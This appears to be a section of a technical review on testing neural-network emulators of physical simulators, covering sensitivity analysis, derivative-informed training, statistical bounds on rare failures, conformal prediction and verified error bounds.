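The last row can't show a worst-case error. A bump of height zero is allowed, so the largest error found by a search should be at least the error without a bump. But the search found an error of 0.83%, while the error without a bump was 1.21%. The search may have maximised something else, such as the change in output, or the two figures may come from different test inputs.

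The active-learning networks also processed about eight times as many training examples in total. Networks trained on fixed data sets made 200 passes through the data, whereas the active-learning networks made 100 further passes after each of about 28 additions. The extra training may explain much of the improvement on inputs without bumps, and some of the improvement on inputs with them. The limit of 600 solver runs also counts only training data, so any solver runs that the search needed were extra.

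Each figure comes from a single trained network, and the training bumps and test bumps came from the same kind of search. Roy and colleagues acknowledge both limits and describe the results as preliminary.

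## Sensitivity analysis: what derivatives and variance indices reveal

Unlike a search, which returns one bad input at a time, sensitivity analysis measures how strongly an output responds to each input or direction of change. It can therefore reveal a weakness before anyone finds a failure. Local sensitivity analysis uses derivatives at a single point in the input space, while global sensitivity analysis averages over the whole input distribution. An analyst can apply either to the emulator, the simulator or the difference between them, but only the difference shows how emulator error grows as the inputs change.

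### Local measures

The length of a Jacobian column, sᵢ = ‖J[:, i]‖, measures how much the whole output responds to input i alone. In the earlier example with outputs x₁² + 3x₂ and x₁x₂, the Jacobian at (1, 2) has rows (2, 3) and (2, 1). Its columns are (2, 2) and (3, 1), with lengths 2.83 and 3.16.

The leading singular direction also accounts for changes to several inputs at once. Here it is about (0.66, 0.75), and a small step along it changes the output by 4.13 times the step's length, more than an equal step in either input alone. The difference can be much larger in high dimensions. If a single output responds with slope 1 to each of the plate's 4,096 stiffness values, every column has length 1, but the largest singular value is 64.

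### Global measures

Sobol' indices divide an output's variance among the inputs. When the inputs are independent, a function f splits into a constant, terms in one input, terms in two inputs, and so on:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

These terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of f. The first-order index of input i is the share of the variance that comes from fᵢ. The total index, Tᵢ, is the share from all terms that contain xᵢ. For f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ with independent standard normal inputs, each of the three terms has variance 1, so the first-order index of x₁ is 1/3 and its total index is 2/3.

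The derivative-based global measure of input i is its average squared derivative:

νᵢ = average of (∂f/∂xᵢ)².

In the same example, ∂f/∂x₁ = 1 + x₂, so ν₁ = 2. Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2016), in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, describe an inequality that links the two measures:

Tᵢ ≤ cᵢνᵢ / Var(f).

The Poincaré constant cᵢ depends only on the distribution of input i. It is 1 for a standard normal input and (b − a)²/π² for an input distributed uniformly between a and b. In the example, the bound is 1 × 2/3, which equals the total index.

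To prove the inequality, let g be the sum of the terms that contain xᵢ. With the other inputs fixed, g averages to zero over xᵢ and has the same derivative with respect to xᵢ as f, because the remaining terms don't contain xᵢ. By the definition of the Poincaré constant, the average of g² over xᵢ is at most cᵢ times the average squared derivative of g. Averaging over the other inputs and dividing by Var(f) gives the inequality.

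The bound is useful because estimating total indices directly takes many runs. A standard estimator takes N(d + 2) runs for d inputs and N random starting points, or about 4.1 million for the plate with N = 1,000. If the simulator supplies gradients, 1,000 runs with one gradient each give an estimate of every νᵢ for one output. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Information Gain in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Linear Inverse Problems* (2023) uses derivative-based bounds for this reason.

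Neighbouring values of a field such as the plate's stiffness are strongly correlated, so the variance split applies only after the analyst rewrites the field as a sum of patterns with independent weights. The analysis then ignores any direction outside those patterns. Derivative-based measures depend on the choice of units. Roustant and colleagues take f = x₁ + x₂ with standard normal inputs and replace each input by its rank, a number between 0 and 1. Each total index stays at 1/2, but each derivative-based measure rises from 1 to infinity.

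An active subspace identifies important combinations of inputs. To find it, the analyst averages the matrix ∇f ∇fᵀ over random inputs, where ∇f is the gradient of f, and keeps the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. For f = (x₁ + x₂)² with independent standard normal inputs, all four entries of this matrix are 8. Its eigenvalues are 16, along (1, 1), and 0, along (1, −1), so f depends only on the sum of the inputs. The diagonal entries are the mean squared partial derivatives ν₁ and ν₂. Both are nonzero, so both inputs matter, but these two values alone don't show that f depends only on the sum.

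### A spike that the averages hide

Suppose a simulator computes F(x) = x for an input spread uniformly between 0 and 1. An emulator reproduces it exactly, except for a triangular spike in the middle that is 0.5 high and 0.0001 wide. At the peak, the emulator is wrong by half the simulator's full range. The mean squared error is

0.5² × 0.0001 / 3 ≈ 0.0000083,

which is only 0.01% of the variance of F, 1/12. Roustant and colleagues describe a screening rule that ignores inputs with a total index below about 5%. This is sensible for explaining variance, but a part of the response with a far smaller share can still contain a very large error.

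The average squared derivative of the error is much more revealing in principle. The spike's sides have slopes of ±10,000, so the average is 10,000² × 0.0001 = 10,000, compared with 1 for the simulator. But an analyst who estimates it from 1,000 random inputs has a 90% chance of missing the spike and getting exactly zero.

With many inputs, even the exact average squared slope can fail to reveal a spike. With d inputs, a spike of fixed height and width w fills a share of the input space proportional to wᵈ. Its squared slope is proportional to 1/w², so it adds an amount proportional to wᵈ⁻² to the average. With three or more inputs, this amount shrinks as the spike gets narrower. For example, a cone-shaped error with height 0.5 and radius 0.05 in a ten-dimensional unit cube has an average squared slope of 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹.

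A single gradient at an ordinary plate was enough to find a bad direction, so the plate's failure was not an isolated spike. Derivatives at a few typical inputs can reveal this kind of weakness, but not a small region of error elsewhere.

### The effective perturbation dimension

Roy and colleagues used column lengths to explain why some of their heat-exchanger emulators were easier to disrupt than others. Their effective perturbation dimension is

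d_eff = (Σ sᵢ)² / Σ sᵢ².

This is the count of sensitive inputs introduced earlier. It also gives a lower bound on the importance of the most sensitive input. Let s_max be the longest column length and ‖s‖ the square root of Σ sᵢ². Each sᵢ is at most s_max, so

‖s‖² = Σ sᵢ² ≤ s_max Σ sᵢ = s_max √d_eff ‖s‖,

and dividing by √d_eff ‖s‖² gives s_max/‖s‖ ≥ 1/√d_eff.

If the Jacobian's columns are perpendicular and each input may change by at most a small ε, changing all the inputs can move the output by up to ε‖s‖, while changing only the most sensitive input can move it by up to εs_max. The ratio s_max/‖s‖ is therefore the share of the full effect that one input can produce. The table gives the averages that Roy and colleagues measured over 50 test inputs. Its last column is calculated from the two measured columns, assuming that the mean length of the Jacobian's columns covers all 102 inputs.

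| Model | d_eff | 1/√d_eff | Mean column length | Implied ‖s‖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POD-DeepONet | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.0003 | 0.030 |
| S-DeepONet | 4.35 | 0.48 | 0.0008 | 0.039 |
| NOMAD | 31.3 | 0.18 | 0.0022 | 0.040 |
| MIMONet | 31.9 | 0.18 | 0.0023 | 0.042 |

POD-DeepONet has the most concentrated sensitivity of the models, but it was not the easiest to disrupt when several inputs could change. Roy and colleagues attribute this to its low overall sensitivity, citing its mean column length. But that mean is low largely because it includes about a hundred inputs with almost no effect. Their theorem uses ‖s‖, which is only about a quarter lower for POD-DeepONet than for the other models. A simpler explanation is that the model responds to one input, so changing others as well adds little.

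A high score doesn't prove that many inputs matter, either. If one input has a column length of 1 and each of the other 101 has a length of 0.054, d_eff is about 32, as it is for MIMONet and NOMAD. The bound guarantees that the first input accounts for at least 18% of the full effect, but that input actually accounts for 88%. The many tiny sensitivities raise the score because the formula adds the lengths before squaring.

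A more basic problem is that a network outputting the sum of its 102 inputs gets the highest possible score, 102, although it is sensitive in only one direction. Roy and colleagues label that score maximum robustness to changes in a few inputs.

The interpretation of the bound also fails for this network. If each input can change by ε, changing them all moves the output by 102ε, while changing one moves it by ε, about 1% as much. The bound would guarantee 10% if the columns were perpendicular, but they are all parallel because the network has a single output.

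Roy and colleagues report that the columns of their own models are nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine below 0.05 over all pairs. That average can be low even if some groups of columns are parallel. Heat added at two neighbouring points on the wall should have almost the same effect, so an accurate emulator should have nearly parallel columns for those points.

### Sensitivity that an accurate emulator inherits

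Roy and colleagues' theorem about inherited sensitivity assumes that the emulator's values are within η of the simulator's throughout a neighbourhood of the input, and that the Jacobians differ by at most Lη, where L is a constant. If the simulator's most sensitive input has a column length of s, some change of size ε in that input moves the emulator's output by at least

εs − εLη − (a term of order ε²).

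As η shrinks, this approaches εs, the simulator's own response.

Under the same assumptions, the emulator error is at most η for any perturbation that stays inside the neighbourhood. For example, with s = 10, η = 0.01, L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the output changes by at least about 1, but the emulator error is at most 0.01.

Roy and colleagues list two possible defences: making the emulator less accurate and spreading its sensitivity more evenly across inputs. Either could make the emulator worse if the simulator responds mainly to one input, such as the inlet velocity.

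### Comparing derivatives with the simulator's adjoint

Comparing the emulator's derivatives with the simulator's is a direct way to find wrong sensitivities. The emulator's derivatives are easy to get, but the simulator's require either many extra runs or an adjoint calculation.

For the plate, the finite element program solves K(x)u = p, where u is the displacement, p is the load and the matrix K depends on the stiffness values x. Suppose the tester wants the derivatives of v·u, a weighted sum of displacements. To study the centre of the plate, v has a 1 at the centre and zeros elsewhere. The adjoint method solves one more linear system, Kᵀλ = v. The derivative with respect to stiffness value i is then

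−λ·(∂K/∂xᵢ)u.

One extra solve therefore gives all 4,096 derivatives, whereas changing the stiffness values one at a time would take 4,096 extra runs.

For example, a spring with stiffness k = 2 under a load of 1 has a displacement of u = 1/k = 0.5. The adjoint equation 2λ = 1 gives λ = 0.5, so the derivative of displacement with respect to stiffness is −0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = −0.25. A linear emulator that also predicts 0.5 at k = 2 but has a derivative of −0.10 would show no error when tested there. At k = 2.1, it would predict 0.490, while the correct displacement is 0.476.

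For a whole displacement field, the tester chooses output weights v, computes the gradient of the weighted sum for both the emulator and the simulator, and subtracts one from the other. This gives Hᵀv, where H is the Jacobian of the error map. If v is the current error e, the result is Hᵀe, the direction on which Sun's Jacobian-error metric is based. If the entries of v are random signs, the tester can estimate the Frobenius norm of H with a few adjoint solves. Finding the leading singular direction of H takes more computation, because the tester has to alternate between multiplying by H and by Hᵀ.

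Two Jacobians can be the same size but describe sensitivity to different inputs. A Jacobian with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) has the same largest singular value as one with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), but the first relates the first input to the first output, and the second relates the second input to the second output. Huang and colleagues compared largest singular values when they found a close match near the Helmholtz resonance, so their result doesn't show that the two programs are sensitive in the same direction.

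### A convection network that relied on the upper atmosphere

An emulator's derivatives can also expose a fault when there are no simulator derivatives to compare them with. A climate model's grid boxes are much wider than a storm cloud, so the model needs a separate formula for the heating and moistening that clouds produce inside each box. Brenowitz and Bretherton (2019), in *Spatially Extended Tests of a Neural Network Parametrization Trained by Coarse-graining*, trained a neural network to replace that formula. They used 80 days of data from a simulated ocean-covered planet with a 4 km grid, averaged over boxes 160 km wide. The network's main inputs were the temperature and humidity at each height above a box.

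When they coupled this network to a coarse atmospheric model, the simulation crashed within days. They then examined the derivatives of heating and moistening at each height with respect to temperature and humidity at each height. These showed that the network relied heavily on the air above 10 km, because conditions there correlate closely with rainfall in the training data.

*Interpreting and Stabilizing Machine-Learning Parametrizations of Convection* (Brenowitz, Beucler and colleagues, 2020) explains that storms probably control the humidity above them, rather than the reverse. The network can still predict well on held-out data, where the two always occur together. In a coupled simulation, however, the network's output changes its next input, so an error in the upper-level humidity can produce false rain, which alters the humidity again.

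When Brenowitz and Bretherton removed temperature and humidity above 10 km from the inputs, the coupled simulations became stable. These simulations made more accurate forecasts than the coarse model did without any formula for unresolved clouds, but their average climate slowly drifted.

This network was not strictly an emulator, because no program computes the correct heating for an arbitrary coarse input. Averaging the fine simulation leaves "no clear target to emulate", as Brenowitz and Bretherton put it, so they had to judge the network's derivatives by physical reasoning.

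The derivatives alone also don't show whether a coupled simulation will crash. Brenowitz, Beucler and colleagues combined them with simplified equations for waves in the atmosphere and calculated which waves would grow. Simulations crashed when the network produced growing waves that travelled faster than 5 metres per second, but growing waves that stayed in place did not cause crashes. The humidity problem doesn't seem to explain every unstable network. In a second family of networks, trained on a different climate model, one ran for years and another with the same architecture crashed every simulation within 2 to 15 days.

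Derivatives don't suit every type of model. *Using machine learning to parameterize moist convection* (2018) used a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The forest's output is a series of flat steps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. The study instead changed each temperature by 0.5 K and each humidity by 0.5 grams per kilogram. Doubling these changes roughly doubled the responses. The responses resembled those of a detailed cloud simulation in some respects.

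### Training an emulator to respond correctly

Penalising changes in an emulator's output suppresses correct responses as well as false ones. If the simulator is F(x) = 10x and the emulator is F̂(x) = bx, this penalty pulls the slope b towards zero, whereas a penalty on the emulator's mismatch with the simulator pulls b towards 10.

Huang and colleagues reject the output penalty for this reason. Their method, StablePDENet, penalises changes in the equation residual instead. In the example, the residual is F̂(x) − 10x = (b − 10)x, so the penalty is zero when the slope is correct. During training, the method searches for a perturbation δ that makes the residual large. It then minimises the squared residual at the perturbed input plus a multiple of

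‖r(x + δ) − r(x)‖² / ‖δ‖²,

where r is the residual. (The formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.)

The next table compares three networks, with results averaged over five training runs. The plain network is trained to minimise the residual on ordinary inputs, and the adversarial one on inputs found by search. StablePDENet adds the sensitivity penalty. Each cell gives the relative error first without a perturbation and then with a perturbation budget of 0.1, measured against the correct solution for the perturbed input.

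| Equation | Plain | Adversarial | StablePDENet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 1.2% / 106% | 2.0% / 9.6% | 2.3% / 4.3% |
| Poisson | 6.6% / 1,560% | 2.6% / 7.9% | 1.5% / 4.5% |
| Burgers | 6.4% / 89% | 7.3% / 28% | 7.2% / 16% |
| Helmholtz | 33% / 37% | 9.0% / 8.5% | 6.5% / 6.1% |

Adversarial training produced most of the improvement for the first three equations, and the sensitivity penalty then cut the remaining error on perturbed inputs by about half. For the Helmholtz equation, the penalty reduced the errors on perturbed and unperturbed inputs by the same proportion, so it improved general accuracy rather than robustness.

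Huang and colleagues tested all three networks on the same perturbations, which they had designed to disrupt the plain network. A search aimed at StablePDENet might therefore find larger errors. Even with these perturbations, StablePDENet's response on the heat problem was 2.7 times as large as the simulator's, compared with 86 times for the plain network.

Derivative-informed training uses the simulator's derivatives as extra training data. Yao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Derivative-Informed Fourier Neural Operator*, minimised the average of

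‖F̂(x) − F(x)‖² + ‖J_F̂(x) − J_F(x)‖²,

where the second norm is the Frobenius norm, so the second term is ‖H‖_F². An emulator that simply stopped responding would do badly on this term wherever the simulator responds strongly.

Full Jacobians are very large on a 64×64 grid, so for their fluid-flow problem Yao and colleagues compared derivatives only between 256 input patterns and 256 output patterns, or 65,536 entries. This makes training practical, but it doesn't directly control how the emulator responds to input changes outside the chosen patterns.

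They found that training on derivatives matched the accuracy of ordinary training with less than a tenth as many simulator runs. For the fluid-flow problem, more data steadily improved the ordinary network's predictions but hardly improved its derivatives. Testing its predictions on held-out data would not have revealed how little the derivatives improved.

They also used the emulators to solve inverse problems, which means working out the input from measurements of the output. The solver adjusts the input by following the emulator's gradients, so wrong derivatives can lead it to a wrong input. For one such problem, a chemical diffusion and reaction equation, the table gives the error in the recovered input relative to the input recovered with the simulator.

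| Training data | 512 runs | 1,024 runs | 2,048 runs | 4,096 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 42.8% | 26.3% | 15.5% | 14.4% |
| Outputs and derivatives | 15.1% | 16.1% | 16.4% | 13.0% |

Training on derivatives helped greatly with few runs but made little difference from 2,048 runs onwards. A Helmholtz problem gave stronger evidence that derivative accuracy matters separately from average accuracy. An ordinary network trained on 4,096 runs predicted outputs about as well as a derivative-trained one with 512 runs, but its derivatives were slightly less accurate and its errors in the recovered input were much larger.

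On the fluid-flow problem, training with derivatives took over 100 times as long. A step on 32 examples took 1.59 seconds of total processor time, compared with 0.014 seconds for the ordinary network. A faster version that compares derivatives on a coarser grid took 0.51 seconds but was less accurate. Yao and colleagues note that simulator runs often take up most of the total computing time for complex systems, so the extra training time matters less.

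These results concern average accuracy and inverse problems, not the worst-case error after a perturbation. The derivative term is an average over random training inputs, so it can miss a narrow spike, just as a global sensitivity measure can.

*Shape Derivative-Informed Neural Operators with Application to Risk-Averse Shape Optimization* (2026) found a similar benefit for fluid flow around objects of varying shape. Adding derivatives to training sets of 512 to 4,096 runs significantly reduced the errors in both outputs and derivatives on 1,024 test cases. For underground fluid flow, *A reduced-order derivative-informed neural operator for subsurface fluid-flow* (Park, Bruer and colleagues, 2025) used less derivative data by keeping only the directions about which the available measurements are most informative.

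*Derivative-Informed Training of Neural Operators On-the-Fly via Sketched Tangent Consistency* (2026) avoids computing and storing the simulator's derivatives in advance by using the governing equation to check the emulator's derivatives along random directions during training. Random directions work better here than in a worst-case test because training doesn't have to sample the most sensitive direction exactly. Reducing the average squared mismatch over random directions lowers the Frobenius norm of H, which limits the mismatch in every direction at that input.

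## Statistical estimates of rare failures and guaranteed bounds

Random sampling can estimate how often an emulator's error exceeds a tolerance. The largest error that a search finds is a lower bound on how large the error can get. Guaranteeing that the error stays below some limit requires a proof that covers every admissible input, and so far researchers have such proofs only for fairly small or specially structured problems.

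### Tests that find no failures

Suppose a share p of all inputs fail, meaning that the error exceeds the tolerance. The chance that N independent random inputs include no failure is (1 − p)^N. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have more than 30 patients. After 1,000 emulator tests without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of inputs fail.

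The Clopper–Pearson interval also applies to tests that find failures. Its upper end is the failure rate at which a test would have a 2.5% chance of finding that few failures or fewer, and its lower end is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of finding that many or more. With no failures in N samples, the upper end is 1 − 0.025^(1/N), or 0.37% for 1,000 samples. With three failures in 1,000 samples, the interval runs from 0.06% to 0.87%.

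Roy and colleagues used this interval for their simulated optical neural operator, where they searched for the worst combination of 32 manufacturing tolerances. None of 1,000 random devices was as bad as the one the search found, so the interval's upper limit for the share of devices that bad is 0.37%. For the four models they tested on 100,000 devices, the limit fell to 0.0037%. Because each interval could be wrong, they also calculated a higher limit, 0.78%, that holds for all 120 models at once with 95% confidence.

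These limits apply only to the distribution the tester sampled, and only if the tester chose the tolerance without looking at the sampled errors.

The Wilks rule instead fixes the share of inputs and estimates an error bound for them. If 95% of inputs have errors below q, the chance that N random inputs all have errors below q is 0.95^N, which first drops under 5% at N = 59. An analyst who tests 59 random inputs can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of inputs have an error no larger than the largest of the 59. The second-largest error among 93 tests gives the same assurance.

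Nuclear safety analysts often use this rule, which according to *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools* is popular because it is simple and suits existing regulations. The rule tends to overestimate the 95th percentile. For a bell curve, that percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, obtained 2.313 from 59 runs, about 41% too high.

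Overestimating the 95th percentile gives no protection against rarer errors. The invented emulator from the first section is wrong by 0.1% on nearly every input and by 50% on one in 10,000. A test of 59 inputs has a 99.4% chance of missing the bad ones, in which case the Wilks limit is 0.1%. The limit would be the same if the bad inputs were wrong by 5,000%. The 3/N rule and the Clopper–Pearson interval do not measure the size of the errors they count either.

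The optical operator shows the difference. All 11 heat-exchanger models whose pressure error exceeded 1% only on the device found by the search passed a Wilks test with a 1% limit. Five other models passed a test with a 5% limit, with worst errors of 4.5–4.9% among the 59 devices, but the search found errors of 6.4–6.9%. The Wilks statements were still correct, because they allow 5% of devices to exceed the limit.

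### Sampling methods for rare failures

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that produces more failures, then corrects for the change by giving each failure the weight p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the original probability density and q(x) is the new one. For example, a standard normal input exceeds 4 with probability 0.00003, so 1,000 ordinary draws will probably contain no such value. If the tester moves the centre of the distribution to 4, half of the draws exceed 4, and 1,000 weighted draws estimate the probability to within about 7%. Ordinary sampling would need about 7 million draws for the same accuracy.

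In high dimensions, the weights become extremely uneven. Suppose a tester widens the spread of every input by 10%. With 30 independent normal inputs, the weighted sample is about as informative as an ordinary sample 1.6 times smaller. With 4,096 inputs, that factor grows to about 10²⁷, because one or two draws carry nearly all the weight. A tester who already knows the sensitive direction can shift the distribution along it alone, but the test is usually meant to find that direction.

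Multilevel splitting avoids weights by approaching the failure region in stages. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted it to neural networks. They define a score s(x) that is zero or more when the network fails. For an emulator, the score could be the error minus the tolerance. The method then works as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 inputs from the original distribution and calculate their scores.
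2. Set a level that the top 10% of the scores reach.
3. Discard the other inputs and copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Give each copy 1,000 small random moves, rejecting any move that takes its score below the level. (If the original distribution isn't uniform, the method also rejects some moves towards less likely inputs.)
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero.

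Each completed stage multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1, and the last stage multiplies it by the share of its inputs that fail. Eleven completed stages and a final share of 30% give an estimate of 3 × 10⁻¹². At that probability, ordinary sampling would need about 330 billion draws to find one failure. If no input can fail, the level never reaches zero, so Webb and colleagues stop once the estimate falls below a chosen floor.

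They tested the method on a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Earlier work had specified 500 properties for this network, and exact verification had shown that only 172 of them can be violated. Splitting found violations of all 172, typically in three seconds per run. Ordinary sampling with 10 billion draws took about three minutes per property and found no violation for eight of the 172. On image classifiers, splitting agreed with ordinary sampling wherever failures were common enough to compare the two, but images with more pixels needed more moves per stage.

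Splitting is much harder to use on emulator error because every move needs a new simulator run. The 11 stages above would take 110 million runs, or about 209 years at one minute each. The smallest settings that Webb and colleagues tried on the collision network were 1,000 inputs and 100 moves. With those settings, 11 stages would still take 1.1 million runs, or about two years.

The method can also miss a small, isolated failure region. It works when the error rises gradually towards the failure, so that the inputs with the highest error at each stage lie closer to it. Around a narrow spike there is no gradual rise, so the copies gather wherever the error happens to be slightly higher, away from the spike. Importance sampling has a similar weakness. If the new distribution rarely produces inputs in the spike, the sample usually contains none, and the estimate can look precise but be far too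 low.

Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss failures rarer than its probability floor, and that some failures may have zero probability under the input distribution. For example, a failure on a rough stiffness field has zero probability if the tester draws only smooth fields.

### Extrapolating from the largest errors

Extreme-value theory extends the pattern of the largest sampled values beyond the sample. For many distributions, the amount by which a value exceeds a high threshold approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution, in which the chance of an excess above y is

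(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale of the tail and ξ sets its shape. If ξ is negative, the tail ends σ/|ξ| above the threshold. For example, with a threshold of 15%, σ = 0.5 percentage points and ξ = −0.1, the fit implies that no error exceeds 20%.

Roy and colleagues fitted this distribution to the largest 1,000 errors among 100,000 random optical devices. For the fluid-flow model, the fitted tail ended at an error of 21.6%, but their search had already found an error of 26.2%. For the cavity-flow model, the tail ended at 2.06%, but the search found an error of 2.54%.

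The fits predicted the largest of the 100,000 sampled errors to within 6% on every task, but this didn't make them reliable for errors beyond the sampled range. If 32 tolerances contribute equally to the error, the worst device's error is 9.8 standard deviations above the mean, while the largest error among 100,000 random devices is only a little more than 4 above it, so the fit has no data between the two.

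CLEVER, a robustness score for classifiers, extrapolates gradients instead of errors. It relies on the Lipschitz constant, which *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) defines as the largest gradient length anywhere in a region. If that length is L, a perturbation of length ε changes the output by at most Lε. For example, if L = 10 and the right label leads by a margin of 2, the classifier keeps that label for every perturbation shorter than 0.2.

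Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, estimate L around an image by drawing 500 batches of 1,024 random points and recording the largest gradient norm in each batch. They fit a distribution with a finite upper limit to the 500 maxima and use that limit as their estimate of L. The score is the margin divided by this estimate.

A score is a valid lower bound only if it is no larger than any perturbation that changes the label. The scores were too large on at most 4% of images for two large image networks, and on 15–25% of images for a third, Inception-v3, depending on the target label. The differences were mostly small.

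Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, constructed a case with a much larger error. He placed a staircase function in front of a fragile network to round each input to one of 255 levels per unit. The resulting network is about as fragile as before, but its gradient is zero at almost every point, so CLEVER rates it as perfectly robust. Joining the steps with very steep ramps makes the function continuous, but CLEVER still overestimates robustness because random points almost never land on a ramp. The example shows that CLEVER estimates a bound without guaranteeing it.

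Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the score is meant for designers who know how their network works and can ignore the rounding when calculating gradients. With this correction, rounding the colours of the input images no longer raised the scores of a 121-layer network. The reply addresses a staircase that the designer knows about, but not a steep region that training happened to create. The ten-dimensional cone from the previous section fills about 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ of the input space, so half a million random points would almost certainly miss it.

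For an emulator, CLEVER would estimate a limit on the change in output, not on the error relative to the simulator. To estimate the error's Lipschitz constant, a tester would also need the simulator's gradient at every sampled point.

### An emulator's own uncertainty estimates

Some emulators give an uncertainty with each prediction, which could serve as a warning. In an ensemble, for example, several networks are trained from different random starts, and the spread of their predictions is the uncertainty.

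*Using Uncertainty Quantification to Characterize and Improve Out-of-Domain Learning for PDEs* (2024) tested several such methods on Fourier neural operators for a heat equation. The networks were trained on coefficients between 1 and 5 and tested on coefficients between 7 and 8. Most methods gave ranges that did not contain the correct solution. The ensemble's range did, and its spread kept tracking the error as the test moved further from the training data. This is encouraging, but the test did not include inputs found by searching for failures.

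Indirect evidence suggests that ensembles could also flag inputs found by search. In the heat-exchanger study, inputs that Roy and colleagues found by searching one model caused a model of a different design to fail only 2–36% of the time, so they suggest combining several designs. Comparing accurate models also helps to distinguish an error from a real change in the simulator's output, because both models would reproduce a real change. On the plate, the original network's worst perturbations hardly affected the retrained one, so comparing the two would have revealed most of the errors.

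A search can, however, look for inputs where all members of the ensemble agree and are wrong. Networks trained on the same simulator runs may share such errors, so a tester should run this search before relying on disagreement to flag errors.

A Gaussian process predicts a standard deviation for each output. To check these predictions, analysts divide each held-out error by its predicted standard deviation. About 95% of the ratios should lie between −2 and 2. Another check combines all the errors into one number that accounts for their correlations. Both checks use held-out inputs, so they show whether the uncertainty is right for typical cases.

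The predicted standard deviation grows with distance from the training runs, but Euclidean distance is a poor guide to uncertainty in high dimensions. If the logarithm of the plate's stiffness has a standard deviation of 1, two unrelated plates are about 90 apart, while a perturbation of that logarithm with a budget of 0.1 has a length of only 6.4. A Gaussian process that uses Euclidean distance would therefore give the perturbed plate nearly the same uncertainty as the original.

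Conformal prediction uses an emulator's errors on a separate set of simulator runs, the calibration set, to put an interval around its next prediction. With 99 calibration runs, the tester sorts the errors by size and takes the 95th smallest as the interval's half-width. If the new input comes from the same distribution as the calibration inputs, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so the simulator's output falls within the interval at least 95% of the time. *Guaranteed prediction sets for functional surrogate models* (2025) applies this guarantee to emulators whose outputs are whole functions.

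The 95% coverage is an average over new inputs and over possible calibration sets. *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators* (2026) shows that the coverage for one particular calibration set follows a beta distribution. With 99 calibration runs, the standard deviation of that coverage is about 2 percentage points, so the true coverage could easily be 92%. When the simulator's output falls outside the interval, the emulator's error can be arbitrarily large. In this simple version, the interval has the same width for every input, so the width doesn't indicate which inputs have large errors.

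Inputs found by search do not come from the calibration distribution, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. More calibration runs help only if they resemble the inputs in question. *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Models using Conformal Prediction* (2024) reports valid coverage for equations unlike those in the training data, provided the calibration and test runs are interchangeable. This condition often fails even without a search. *Conformal Prediction for Time-Dependent PDEs* (2026) notes that a changing system's later states usually follow a different distribution from its earlier ones. Reweighting the calibration errors could correct for this, but the required ratio of probability densities is generally unknown.

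*Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) also perturbs the calibration inputs, and finds that coverage varies steadily with the strength of those perturbations. An emulator tester could search around each calibration input, run the simulator at the input the search finds, and use the emulator's errors there to calibrate the interval. The interval would then cover inputs found by the same search around new cases, but not necessarily those found by a stronger search.

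*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) calculates how much any allowed perturbation can change the network's output and widens the interval accordingly, so it doesn't depend on one search. It also handles regression. But the guarantee is for the correct answer at the unperturbed input, so someone testing an emulator would still have to allow for how much the perturbation changes the simulator's output.

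### How guaranteed upper bounds work

The simplest guaranteed bound is the product of the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers. If each of 21 layers can stretch a change by a factor of at most 1.5, the whole network can stretch it by at most 1.5²¹, or about 5,000. The true factor is usually much smaller, because a single change rarely gets the maximum stretch in every layer.

Interval propagation computes a lower and an upper bound on each unit's value. Many networks use the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Suppose the output is ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), with x between 0 and 1. The first term lies between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so interval propagation bounds the output between 0 and 2, although it is always 1. The bound is loose because the method ignores that both terms depend on the same x, and over many layers it can become too loose to be useful. Linear bound propagation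 keeps this dependence by bounding each unit with linear functions of x instead of constants, and gives exactly 1 here.

Mixed-integer verification represents the network exactly. If z lies between −l and u, the equation y = ReLU(z) is equivalent to

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ub, y ≤ z + l(1 − b),

where b is either 0 or 1. Setting b = 1 forces y = z, and setting b = 0 forces y = 0. An optimisation program then maximises the output over all admissible inputs and all choices of b. If it finishes, the answer is the exact maximum, and if it stops early, it still gives a valid upper bound. A network with 100 such units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of b. The program can rule out many of them together, but the work can still grow exponentially with the size of the network.

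### Power-flow emulators

Electricity grids provide the most developed examples of guaranteed bounds for emulators. Grid operators repeatedly solve the optimal power flow problem, which is to find the cheapest generator settings that meet demand without overloading any line. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) calculated worst-case guarantees for neural networks that predict these settings, for grids with up to 300 buses (the points where lines, generators and loads connect).

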